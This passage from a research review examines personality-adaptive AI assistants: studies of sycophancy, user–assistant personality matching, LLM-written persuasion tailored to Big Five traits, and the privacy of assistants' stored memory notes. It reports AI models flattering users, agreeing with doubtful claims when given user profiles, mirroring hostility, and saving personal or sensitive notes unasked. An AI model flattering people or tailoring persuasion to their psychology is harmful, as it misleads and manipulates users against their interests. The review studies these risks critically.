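Adapting to Ana's personality might lead her to like the assistant's answer, do better at the task (for example, by negotiating a higher salary), or be better off a year later, in a job that suits her and no more anxious than before. A policy can achieve one of these without the others. It can also serve someone else's aims, as when a seller adapts a pitch to change her mind.

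*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can prefer answers that don't benefit them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its answers 9 per cent higher and trusted it more. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

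Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so even if some were really in the right, the two groups should have been equally right on average. The difference in their judgement therefore came from the flattery. Controlling for personality and other characteristics barely changed the effects.

### Do people like an assistant that resembles them?

Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, had 150 Americans spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a GPT-4o assistant. Each group of 50 used an assistant that displayed all five traits at the same level (low, medium or high), with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. The medium assistant got better ratings than the low one on all six measures, including trust and enjoyment, and better ratings than the high one on likeability and perceived intelligence. One participant called the high assistant "exhausting" and compared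 it to a teenage cheerleader.

This result favours one moderate manner for everyone. Rahman and Desai also argue for matching, because people whose traits were closer to their assistant's gave higher ratings, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.30. They measured closeness as

closeness = 1 − distance / √80

where the distance is the straight-line distance between the two sets of five scores, and √80 is the largest distance possible. They gave the assistants scores of 1, 3 or 5 on every trait. The table adds Mara's closeness to each assistant, using her questionnaire averages.

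| Assistant | Median likeability (1 to 5) | Median closeness to its users | Closeness to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traits low | 4.00 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| All traits medium | 4.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| All traits high | 4.30 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The best-liked assistant was also the closest in personality to most people, because most people score nearer to 3 than to 1 or 5 on most traits. Closeness would therefore correlate with liking even if users cared only about avoiding a dull or gushing assistant. When Rahman and Desai controlled for which assistant each person had used, closeness explained only another 1 to 2.5 per cent of the variation in the five ratings they report. The gain was barely statistically significant for trust and not significant for the other four ratings.

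Even that remainder could come from the users rather than the match. Among people with the same assistant, closeness depends entirely on their own traits. Those closest to the high assistant were outgoing, agreeable and calm, and such people may rate any assistant generously. Ju and Aral found in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025) that agreeable and conscientious people gave higher ratings to their teamwork with an AI partner whose personality was random. (In the low group, this habit would make matching look worse than it is.)

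Random assignment would remove both problems. Researchers would measure everyone's traits, then randomly give each person an assistant set to either their own profile or another participant's. Both groups would then have similar shares of generous raters and gushing assistants.

Earlier experiments are also inconclusive. In some of the studies Rahman and Desai review, people preferred a personality similar to their own. In another, they preferred a complementary one, and in a study of a health assistant, matching made no significant difference. Where matching helped, the matched trait was often extraversion.

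### The task may matter more than the match

Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, had 26 people each use an extraverted, a conscientious and a neutral version of GPT-4.1. Each person planned a holiday in Turkey with one version, chose a smartphone with another and checked claims about a detox diet with the third. The researchers varied the order and which version was used for which task. The table shows average ratings of trust and willingness to rely on the assistant.

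| Task | Extraverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Choosing a phone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Checking a diet claim | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

A different style ranked first in each task. The participants' comments help explain this. Some welcomed follow-up questions about a holiday but found them tiresome when they just wanted a phone recommendation. Each average comes from only eight or nine people, so the exact order could easily change in another sample.

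The more extraverted people were relative to their conscientiousness, the more they also trusted the extraverted assistant over the conscientious one. This is better evidence for mirroring than the correlations in *Vibe Check*, because each person rated both assistants, so a tendency to rate generously cancels out. The effect is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.47, but the sample was small and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.74. Most participants were young men in computing. Abukar and colleagues also did not fully check the answers for accuracy, and greater trust in a wrong answer about a detox diet would be harmful.

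The participants liked the idea of choosing a style themselves just as much as the idea of automatic adaptation. A menu of styles needs no trait profile, and people could choose one style when asking about a holiday and another when asking about a phone.

In the study by Yunusov and colleagues, analytical students rated GPT-4 higher and idealistic students rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher, but neither model adapted to its users. Only four students of each type used each model, so differences in task success could explain much of the pattern. "Guardians", Keirsey's responsible and detail-oriented type, gave Claude an average of 1.75 out of 5 for analysing loan data, compared with 3.5 for GPT-4. The loan questions had right answers, and students who pasted large parts of the data into the chat were less likely to get them. Two or three failed attempts could produce an average of 1.75 even if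 personality had no effect on the ratings.

### Doing better at the task

Ju and Aral ran the largest experiment on pairing user and assistant personalities. They randomly set each Big Five trait of a GPT-4o assistant to high or low and paired the assistants with 1,258 Americans, who had filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's report. Another 1,168 people then rated the 7,266 advertisements.

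The worst combination was an extraverted person with a conscientious assistant, which lowered quality by 0.39 standard deviations. Quality also fell for conscientious people with an agreeable assistant (by 0.29) and for neurotic people with a conscientious one (by 0.26). The statistical model compares people at opposite ends of each trait scale, so differences between typical users would be smaller.

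Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor difference between the user's and the assistant's traits explains which pairings work. All three bad combinations pair different traits, and extraverts wrote better text with an extraverted assistant, but people high in openness wrote better text with a conscientious one. A developer would need to test all 25 combinations of a user trait and an assistant trait, and probably repeat the tests for each kind of task and model.

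The study's title claims that pairing improves collaboration, but every assistant in the experiment had a personality prompt. The experiment therefore can't show whether the best pairing would work better than a good assistant without a personality prompt.

The participants also rated the teamwork, and no pairing had a reliable effect on those ratings, even though some pairings produced worse advertisements. A company that chose assistants by user ratings alone might never have noticed the difference in quality.

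### Simulated users and model judges

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* covers many more conversations (9,000) but no real users. One language model played a customer with a single strong trait, such as "disagreeable" or "open", and another helped that customer book a hotel or restaurant. Versions of the helper differed only in the information they had about the customer's personality. Two other models read pairs of conversations and chose the version that the customer would probably find more satisfying.

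| System | Information about personality | Preferred to Neutral | Met the customer's requirements (1 to 5) | Truthfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | – | 4.41 | 4.71 |
| Try | Descriptions of all the traits, and an instruction to adapt to the customer's behaviour | 60% to 35% | 4.53 | 4.61 |
| Oracle | The customer's actual trait and its description | 57% to 39% | 4.49 | 4.54 |

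The system that wasn't told the customer's trait did slightly better than Oracle, which was, and won their direct comparison by 52 to 43 per cent. The label made things worse for introverts such as Mara. With these customers, Oracle lost to Neutral by 38 to 55 per cent, while Try beat Neutral by 62 to 30. Introverted customers showed few signs of their trait in short booking conversations, so the label may have led Oracle to adapt to behaviour they weren't showing.

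Satisfaction and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Oracle won by the most with open customers, 82 to 17 per cent, but its truthfulness with them fell from 4.56 to 3.95. With neurotic customers it won by 64 to 35 per cent but met their requirements slightly less well than the neutral system did.

The main danger of mirroring appeared with disagreeable customers. Given the label, Qwen3 and Gemini answered hostility with hostility, though GPT-4o mostly did not. Across all three models, Oracle lost to Neutral by 68 to 32 per cent with these customers. Yet the judges scored Oracle as much better adapted to them, at 3.17 out of 5 compared with 1.29 for Neutral, so a developer who measured only adaptation would have counted the rudeness as a success.

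A simulated customer can't show how a real disagreeable person reacts, because it has no feelings and no real booking at stake. People who judged 175 of the pairs agreed with the model judges 59 per cent of the time and with each other 47 per cent of the time. But they were guessing what someone else would like, so the agreement may partly reflect a shared stereotype of, say, a neurotic customer. The simulations are most useful for finding failures such as the mirrored hostility, which developers can fix before real users encounter them.

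### The objection that mirroring rewards agreement

Critics of mirroring can argue that people often need an assistant whose personality differs from their own. An anxious person who gets anxious answers may avoid more and more situations, and a hostile person who gets hostile answers may come to regard hostility as normal. An agreeable person may get an assistant that never disagrees. If the developer trains the assistant on user ratings, it will learn to do more of whatever pleased users.

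There is fairly good evidence that agreeable assistants tend to flatter. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters and respond to 4,950 statements of opinion that invited agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. However, models usually agreed less when playing a character than when responding as a plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36 per cent of the opinions as a plain assistant and with an average of 5 per cent in character. An assistant that mirrors its user's personality therefore risks flattering agreeable users more than disagreeable ones, though not necessarily more than current assistants flatter everyone.

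Real users also associate sycophancy with agreeableness. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy correlated at 0.47 with ratings of its agreeableness and at 0.27 with ratings of its extraversion. Ju and Aral's chat logs also fit the objection. In their three worst pairings, the assistant questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more.

Information about the user can increase flattery even without an instruction to mirror. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users and measured how often the models went along with a claim they should have challenged. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the matching user raised that rate by 7 percentage points on average. Another user's profile hardly changed it, so the increase came from the profile's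 content, not its mere presence. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, which suggests that developers can largely prevent it.

These profiles described a person rather than listing five trait scores, and a bare score, such as 0.38 for extraversion, gives a model much less to agree with. The messages were also written to suit the matching profile, so the profile may have made a doubtful claim look better supported. None of these experiments followed anxious or hostile people over time, so it is plausible but untested that mirroring makes them more so.

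### The reply that good teachers and doctors adapt too

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that stored user profiles can increase a model's agreement with the user, but argues that a model can take account of someone's self-image and still give constructive guidance. Similarly, a good doctor gives a frightened patient and a calm one the same diagnosis but explains it differently.

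The reply convincingly defends adaptation in general, but it gives little support to mirroring, since a good doctor doesn't respond to a patient's fear by becoming afraid. It also doesn't show that five trait scores are the right information to adapt to. Doctors and teachers mostly respond to what patients and students say and do, which is closer to the Try system than to Oracle. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers have linked learners' traits to the kinds of feedback they prefer, but have hardly studied how personality affects learners' responses to feedback from a language model.

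Doctors also have a goal other than the patient's approval, and they find out at the next appointment whether the treatment worked. An assistant trained on ratings has neither safeguard. Asking it the same question with opposite profiles and comparing the answers is a partial substitute. Ana and Tom might get different opening sentences about an operation, but the risks and the recommendation should be the same. This check would catch a changed fact more easily than a changed emphasis, which can also be enough to change a decision.

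### A trial with other people's profiles

A trial that could settle the question would give several thousand people the sixty-item questionnaire and then let them use an assistant for a few months. It would randomly assign each person to an assistant that received their true profile, a shuffled profile (another participant's scores) or no profile. Participants would not know which group they were in. The table shows what the main possible results would suggest.

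| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True beats shuffled, and shuffled equals none | The right scores help |
| True equals shuffled, and both beat none | Any profile improves the writing |
| None beats both | One good manner is better |
| True beats shuffled on liking but loses on welfare | Adaptation pleases people at their own expense |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test already has this structure, with matched, mismatched and absent profiles, but it uses invented users and measures only agreement. In a trial with people, participants could rate each conversation to show how much they liked it, and independent markers could grade the plans and letters they produced to measure performance. To assess welfare, the researchers could ask participants at the end about anxiety, loneliness and decisions they regretted. They could also check a sample of conversations for claims that the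 assistant should have challenged.

The assistant would need a fixed policy for using the scores. Otherwise, mirroring the user's personality might help some people and complementing it might help others, and a null result would be hard to interpret. Some shuffled profiles will happen to resemble the true one, so the researchers should also test whether outcomes get worse as the distance between the shuffled and true profiles grows. *Vibe Check* looked for the same pattern, but here chance would determine each person's distance.

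To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the trial needs about 2 × (2.8 / 0.1)² = 1,568 people in each, or roughly 4,700 across all three. That would still be too few to reliably detect moderate harm to the people the objection is about. If one participant in ten is highly anxious, each group has about 157 such people, enough to reliably detect only effects above 0.3 standard deviations. The trial should therefore recruit extra anxious and disagreeable people and report their results separately.

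## Using trait scores to tailor persuasion

Tailored persuasion means fitting a message to its recipient so that they are more likely to believe or do what the sender wants. It is often called microtargeting in politics and advertising. Suppose a recruitment agency earns a fee if Ana takes the job in the other city. If her profile shows that she worries a lot, the agency's chatbot can emphasise the company's stability and generous sick pay and not mention the long hours.

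If Ana asks an assistant for advice, it might reassure her in the same words as the agency's chatbot. But the assistant's task is to help her decide well, so a good answer could talk her out of the move. The agency chose its chatbot's goal before she typed anything. Advice and persuasion can overlap, for example when a shopping assistant's developer earns a commission on some products. One way to check for this is to ask whether the advice would change if the sender had nothing to gain.

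### One phone, two readers

For *Personalized Persuasion*, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five advertisements for the same mobile phone, one for each Big Five trait. The version for extraverts included the line "With XPhone, you'll always be where the excitement is". For neurotic readers, that line became "Stay safe and secure with the XPhone", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*.

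Both lines are about equally true of any phone and differ only in the reason they give for wanting one, which is excitement in the first and protection in the second. A longer version for extraverts might describe group calls from a party, while one for neurotic readers might describe an emergency button and a battery that lasts until they get home. The version for neurotic readers could also cause some of the worry it offers to relieve.

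In a study of phone advertisements, the 324 participants rated an advertisement more highly the better it matched their own personality. However, the study did not include a generic advertisement for comparison. If a matched advertisement scores d higher than a generic one and a mismatched advertisement scores d lower, the gap between matched and mismatched is 2d, twice what an advertiser would gain by replacing a good generic advertisement with tailored ones.

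### The Facebook campaigns

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, measured purchases and app installs instead of ratings. They couldn't give millions of Facebook users a questionnaire, so they targeted users by Likes typical of people with high or low trait scores. Liking "Stargate", for example, suggested introversion. In two campaigns, they showed two versions of an advertisement to audiences at both ends of a trait. In the third, they compared a puzzle game's usual advertisement with a calmer one written for its mostly introverted audience.

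| Product and trait | People reached | Compared with | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people: matched | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, extraversion | 3,129,993 | Mismatched advertisement | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app, openness | 84,176 | Mismatched advertisement | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game, extraversion | 534,250 | Usual advertisement | 374 | 324 |

People were 1.54 times as likely to buy from the beauty retailer when the advertisement matched their personality, but this amounted to only about five extra purchases per 100,000 people. The retailer still benefited because its advertising cost per sale fell from about £12.70 to £8.10. The relative gain was smallest for the puzzle game, the only campaign that compared matched advertisements with an ordinary one.

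Matching explains less of the crossword result than it seems to. The advertisement written for people low in openness had a much higher install rate than the other version among those people (0.96 per cent compared with 0.41), but it also had a slightly higher rate among people high in openness (0.54 per cent compared with 0.48). Showing it to everyone would have worked at least as well as matching. Similarly, the calmer puzzle advertisement may just have been better, although Matz and colleagues report further analyses that suggest this isn't the whole explanation.

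Another problem with these experiments is that the advertising platform's algorithm decides which users see each advertisement, partly based on its content (*New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, 2024). Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people within it. In the crossword campaign, one version reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926. Either unequal budgets or the algorithm could explain this gap. The purchases and installs were real, but the advertisements' wording may not have caused all of the difference in them.

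### Cambridge Analytica

The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made personality targeting famous. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports that the firm used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities. The firm worked on Donald Trump's campaign and closed in 2018, after several countries opened investigations.

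It is unknown whether Cambridge Analytica's use of personality scores changed any votes. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) consider the firm's actual impact difficult to establish and its early claims probably exaggerated in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. A British parliamentary committee concluded that targeting people's fears and prejudices contributes to a "democratic crisis", but that is a judgement about the practice, not a measurement of its effect. Statements by Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, are also weak evidence because he was selling the service.

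### Messages written by language models

Tailoring a message used to require a person to write each version. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had GPT-3 and later ChatGPT write the versions from one-sentence prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In most of their tests, people compared or rated versions written for different personalities. Matching worked most consistently for extraversion and openness, and never for agreeableness. The researchers left out neuroticism because they expected a calm message to appeal to both anxious and calm people. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

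Their last study compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. Returning participants had filled in a personality questionnaire six to nine months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements tailored to each person's most extreme trait out of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome 0.24 points higher than the generic one, and said they would pay $58 more for the trip. For Nike trainers, neither difference was statistically significant. A weekend trip gives a writer more to adapt than a shoe does, because it can include museums or nightclubs.

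The writing was crude by current standards. ChatGPT ended one advertisement for Rome by inviting the reader to "experience the extraverted side of life", although the prompt prohibited mentioning personality traits. When given several traits, it tended to write a separate sentence for each. Newer models would probably make both mistakes less often.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested one-line phone advertisements that GPT-3.5 wrote to appeal to openness or neuroticism. People high in openness rated the openness advertisement higher than other readers did. Highly neurotic people rated the neuroticism advertisement slightly lower than others did, though this difference could be due to chance. The openness result is also uncertain, because open people may like phone advertisements more, whichever trait they target.

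Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, found that GPT-4 often changed the argument along with the style. Its smartwatch advertisement for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments, while the version for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art". Matching messages to readers' personalities worked for only one of four combinations of trait and topic. When the prompts required both versions to mention the same features, it worked for most combinations.

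However, participants generally preferred an extraverted style for a music festival and an agreeable one for disaster relief, whatever their own personality. The preference for the extraverted festival message was about as strong as the study's largest effect from matching a message to the reader's personality. An advertiser that knows nothing about its readers could therefore gain a lot by choosing a style that suits the product.

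For politics, Simchon and colleagues used real Facebook advertisements and versions that GPT-3 and ChatGPT had rewritten for people high or low in openness. They measured mismatch as

mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

with both scores in standard deviations from the average. For each extra unit of mismatch, people rated the real advertisements 0.07 to 0.08 points less persuasive on a five-point scale. The fall was 0.03 points for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's, which was not significant. Warnings may offer little protection. As its title indicates, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that openness-matched political advertisements kept their advantage when people knew about the targeting.

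### Personalised messages against generic ones

The largest experiments compare personalised messages with good generic ones, but they don't use trait scores. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader, such as age, religion and party, and had it write a 200-word political argument. Compared with reading nothing, generic arguments moved opinions by 6.2 percentage points, correctly personalised ones by 4.8, and ones personalised with false information by 3.1.

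*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whole conversations with 19 models. Some conversations were personalised using people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and sometimes also demographic and political details. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by no more than one point with any method. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence increased it by 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. However, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

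In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, GPT-5.4 argued against experts' advice on a fictional flood barrier. Some versions explained the arguments through the participant's work or hobbies, some had a warm tone, and some did both. The plain version, which did neither, persuaded people most. This may be partly because the tailored versions announced the tailoring with openings such as "Let me explain it based on your background in", whereas a covert persuader would hide it.

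In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals personalised by demographic group raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both.

The table compares the main studies of messages written by language models.

| Study | Information used | People | Compared with | Effect of personalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
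| Matz and colleagues, last study | Big Five | 297 | Generic message | Rome: d = 0.16; trainers: d = 0.08 (not significant) |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness or neuroticism | 400 | Ratings by unmatched readers | Openness: +0.43 points out of 5; neuroticism: −0.16 (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues, last study | Four Big Five traits | 210 | Message for the opposite end of the trait | d = 0.27 to 0.68 |
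| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT versions | Openness | About 800 | Greater mismatch | +0.03 points out of 5 per unit less mismatch |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | 8,587 | Generic message | −1.4 percentage points (not significant) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, demographics and politics | 76,977 | Conversation without personalisation | +0.43 percentage points |
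| Yazan and colleagues | Work and hobbies | 407 | Generic conversation | Less persuasive |

Of these studies, only the one with 297 people tests Big Five scores against a generic message. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that demographic facts are the wrong information to use, because people may not care much about them, and that personality should work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their own result doesn't rule out effective personalisation. That is fair, but the case for using personality still depends mostly on comparisons with mismatched messages, which can make the benefit look twice as large.

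Most of these studies also measure ratings or opinions, but a message that someone rates as persuasive may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that most increased actions such as signing a petition. In the charity experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's expressed personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

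### How wrong guesses dilute the effect

The studies that used questionnaire scores had fairly accurate information about each person. A chatbot usually has to guess. Suppose again that matching gains d and mismatching loses d. If the chatbot guesses correctly which side of average a user is on with probability p, the expected gain is

p × d + (1 − p) × (−d) = d × (2p − 1)

At p = 0.5, the gains and losses cancel out. The table applies the formula to GPT-4's accuracies after fifteen messages in the experiment by Peters and colleagues, with d set to the 0.24-point gain for the Rome advertisement.

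| GPT-4's role in the chat | p | Share of d that remains | Expected gain (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 0.54 | 8% | 0.02 |
| Getting acquainted | 0.57 | 14% | 0.03 |
| Probing for personality | 0.65 | 30% | 0.07 |
| Always correct | 1.00 | 100% | 0.24 |

This dilution also makes the effect very hard to detect. If each person rates both messages, a study needs about 300 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the Rome effect of d = 0.16. Detecting an effect 8 per cent as large would take about 48,000 people.

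The losses from mismatching may be larger than the gains from matching. If a match gains g and a mismatch loses l, tailoring helps on average only when p is greater than l / (g + l). If l is twice g, p must exceed 0.67, a level GPT-4 did not reach even when it probed for personality. The demographic experiments suggest that such an imbalance is possible, since false information did clear harm while correct information helped little or not at all. The imbalance may be smaller for personality, because a message that is slightly too lively is probably less off-putting than one that assumes the wrong religion.

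A sender can reduce the dilution by tailoring only when the inferred score is extreme and using the generic message for everyone else. If inferred scores correlate with self-reports at 0.44, as the probing chatbot's did, an inferred score two standard deviations from average is on the correct side of average 84 per cent of the time, under the same bell-curve assumptions as before. About 67 per cent of d then remains. At the plain assistant's correlation of 0.12, those figures fall to 60 and 19 per cent. Only about one user in 22 has an inferred score that extreme.

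### Small effects and long conversations

Those who believe personality targeting is powerful reply that small effects add up across millions of people. Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 responses and estimated that perfectly matched political advertisements would persuade 2,490 more people than advertisements with a typical mismatch, a difference larger than the winning margin in many elections.

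The simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the scale's midpoint, which is much easier to achieve than changing their vote. It also assumes accurate openness scores. If scores guessed from ordinary chats kept only 8 per cent of the effect, the figure would fall to about 200. An opposing campaign can also use the same method.

The argument is stronger for advertising and for people with extreme scores. Once the system exists, another tailored message costs almost nothing, so even a tiny gain can be profitable. A campaign could also seriously harm a few people without noticeably changing the average effect. In 2017, Matz and colleagues gave the example of casino advertisements aimed at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling.

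Another reply is that a long conversation can improve p. A chatbot that probes for personality keeps nearly four times as much of d as an ordinary chat does. But keeping half of d requires p = 0.75, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 between inferred scores and self-reports, far above the probing chatbot's 0.44.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model changed people's opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The models could respond to objections even without personalisation, which may be why extra information about each person added so little. If Ana tells the recruitment chatbot that she is afraid she will have no friends in the new city, it can describe the company's social clubs without estimating her neuroticism.

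## Psychological profiles in deployed assistants: privacy and law

When Ana tells the recruitment chatbot that she is afraid of having no friends in the new city, what she says is stated data. If the chatbot then rates her as probably high in neuroticism, that rating is inferred data. Stored data is what the system keeps for later conversations, and it can include both kinds. A questionnaire score lies between stated and inferred data, because Ana gives the answers deliberately and a formula turns them into a number.

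A system can infer something about a user without storing it. The chatbot might infer that Ana is anxious, soften one reply and keep no record of the inference. Deleting a stored score achieves little if the company keeps Ana's messages, because a model can compute the score again from them.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

The most detailed evidence about an assistant's stored data comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026). Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to the researchers. At the time, ChatGPT's memory included short notes that it saved during conversations, such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." The researchers found 2,050 of these notes, from 65 of the 80 users.

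To find out who had initiated each note, they searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". Only 84 messages contained one, so ChatGPT apparently saved 96 per cent of the notes without a request. The phrases they list are English, and more than 60 per cent of the participants lived in Europe, so the search may have missed some requests. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched in four languages, allowed for misspellings and still found no request before 95 per cent of 7,051 notes from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details unasked, but in Zaman and Hoque's own tests the "memory updated" notification didn't always appear.

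Dash and colleagues report that 28 per cent of the notes contained personal data, such as names or details of someone's economic situation. GPT-4o labelled the notes and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on average. The 28 per cent figure is also too low as a legal estimate, because EU law counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. Each note belonged to someone's account, so nearly all of them would qualify.

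GPT-4o also put 7 per cent of the 2,050 notes, or about 144, in the law's more sensitive "special categories", mostly because they concerned health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. If GPT-4o's labels are right, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of these notes unasked even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive matters.

In the study, 52 per cent of the notes contained psychological information. Most of these concerned desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14 per cent (7 per cent of all notes) concerned emotions. Some were intimate, such as a note that a user feared failure in major career decisions. The researchers sorted the notes into seven kinds of mental state, with no category for traits, so the study can't show how often ChatGPT described someone's personality.

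Most notes stayed close to what users had written. GPT-4o judged that 77 per cent repeated or paraphrased the user, 14 per cent followed logically, and 9 per cent had weak support or none. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana." (The abstract's claim that 84 per cent of memories were directly grounded is less informative. It comes from the average share of a note's words that also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier notes.)

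### How a note differs from a score

Ana could check the note about her fear of failure more easily than a neuroticism score of 0.72. She knows whether career decisions frighten her, and she could probably find the conversation the note came from. The score would combine weak evidence from many messages, and she would need to know its scale and norm group to understand it.

Scores are also easier than notes to use for purposes that Ana never considered. A company can rank a million users by neuroticism or send one advertisement to the top tenth, which is much harder with a million differently worded notes. However, notes can reveal far more, because they may contain Ana's name, employer or diagnosis, which five trait scores don't, and anyone who has her notes can ask a model to estimate the scores.

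Notes can also record a temporary state as a lasting one. In an example from Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT stored a passing complaint as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They report that 41 per cent of the notes in their sample disclosed health information, but this seems too high. The model that classified the notes also gave 82 per cent of them its lowest risk score, which was meant for texts with no personal health data. Most of the supposed health disclosures were details such as age or occupation.

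ChatGPT's memory has changed since both teams' data were collected. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, so that a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. This should reduce the problem of outdated notes, but the 96 per cent figure now describes the system poorly, because the new process doesn't depend on requests. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT showed a summary by default instead of individual notes, and that data exports no longer seemed to include the notes. Researchers would therefore have trouble repeating either study.

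### What the companies tell users

No main assistant is publicly known to compute Big Five scores for its users. The published descriptions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cover facts, preferences and summaries about users, but a company could compute scores without announcing it.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can read and correct the memory summary, but that the summary may omit some of what ChatGPT can use. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved fact completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any other copy in files or connected apps. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* repeats that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive details unless asked.

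Anthropic gives users of its assistant, Claude, a more direct view of what it remembers about them. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, describes a list of short files that users can read, edit or delete. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Personality isn't among the listed examples of sensitive subjects, and *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences and working style among the things Claude remembers. A file could therefore describe someone as cautious and orderly without giving a trait score. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories made from it, and data exports include those memories.

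Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, lists "personalised insights" generated by Gemini among the data that Google collects. The phrase could cover a personality description, but there is no evidence that it does. Users can review a memory summary, and Google states that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show advertisements. It keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google promises that Gemini will try to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive matters such as health. The business version infers some things about its users, including stylistic preferences and location, according to Google's *Configure personalization and memory*.

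These controls mostly cover what an assistant remembers. A user who deletes every memory still cannot check what the model infers from the next message.

### Inference from anonymised logs

Companies and researchers often remove names and other identifying details from chat logs before sharing them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a model could still infer about the users. They took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which people explicitly described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Llama 3.3 70B then guessed each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. The table shows the share of correct guesses, calculated from the results for each group.

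| Attribute | Correct guesses | Always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age group (four options) | 52% | 40% |

The model clearly recovered information that the filter was meant to hide, but only the result for country is strong. Country may have been easy to infer, because writing in Portuguese suggests Brazil and the filter wasn't designed to remove mentions of local currency. For gender, the model improved on always answering "male" by about ten percentage points.

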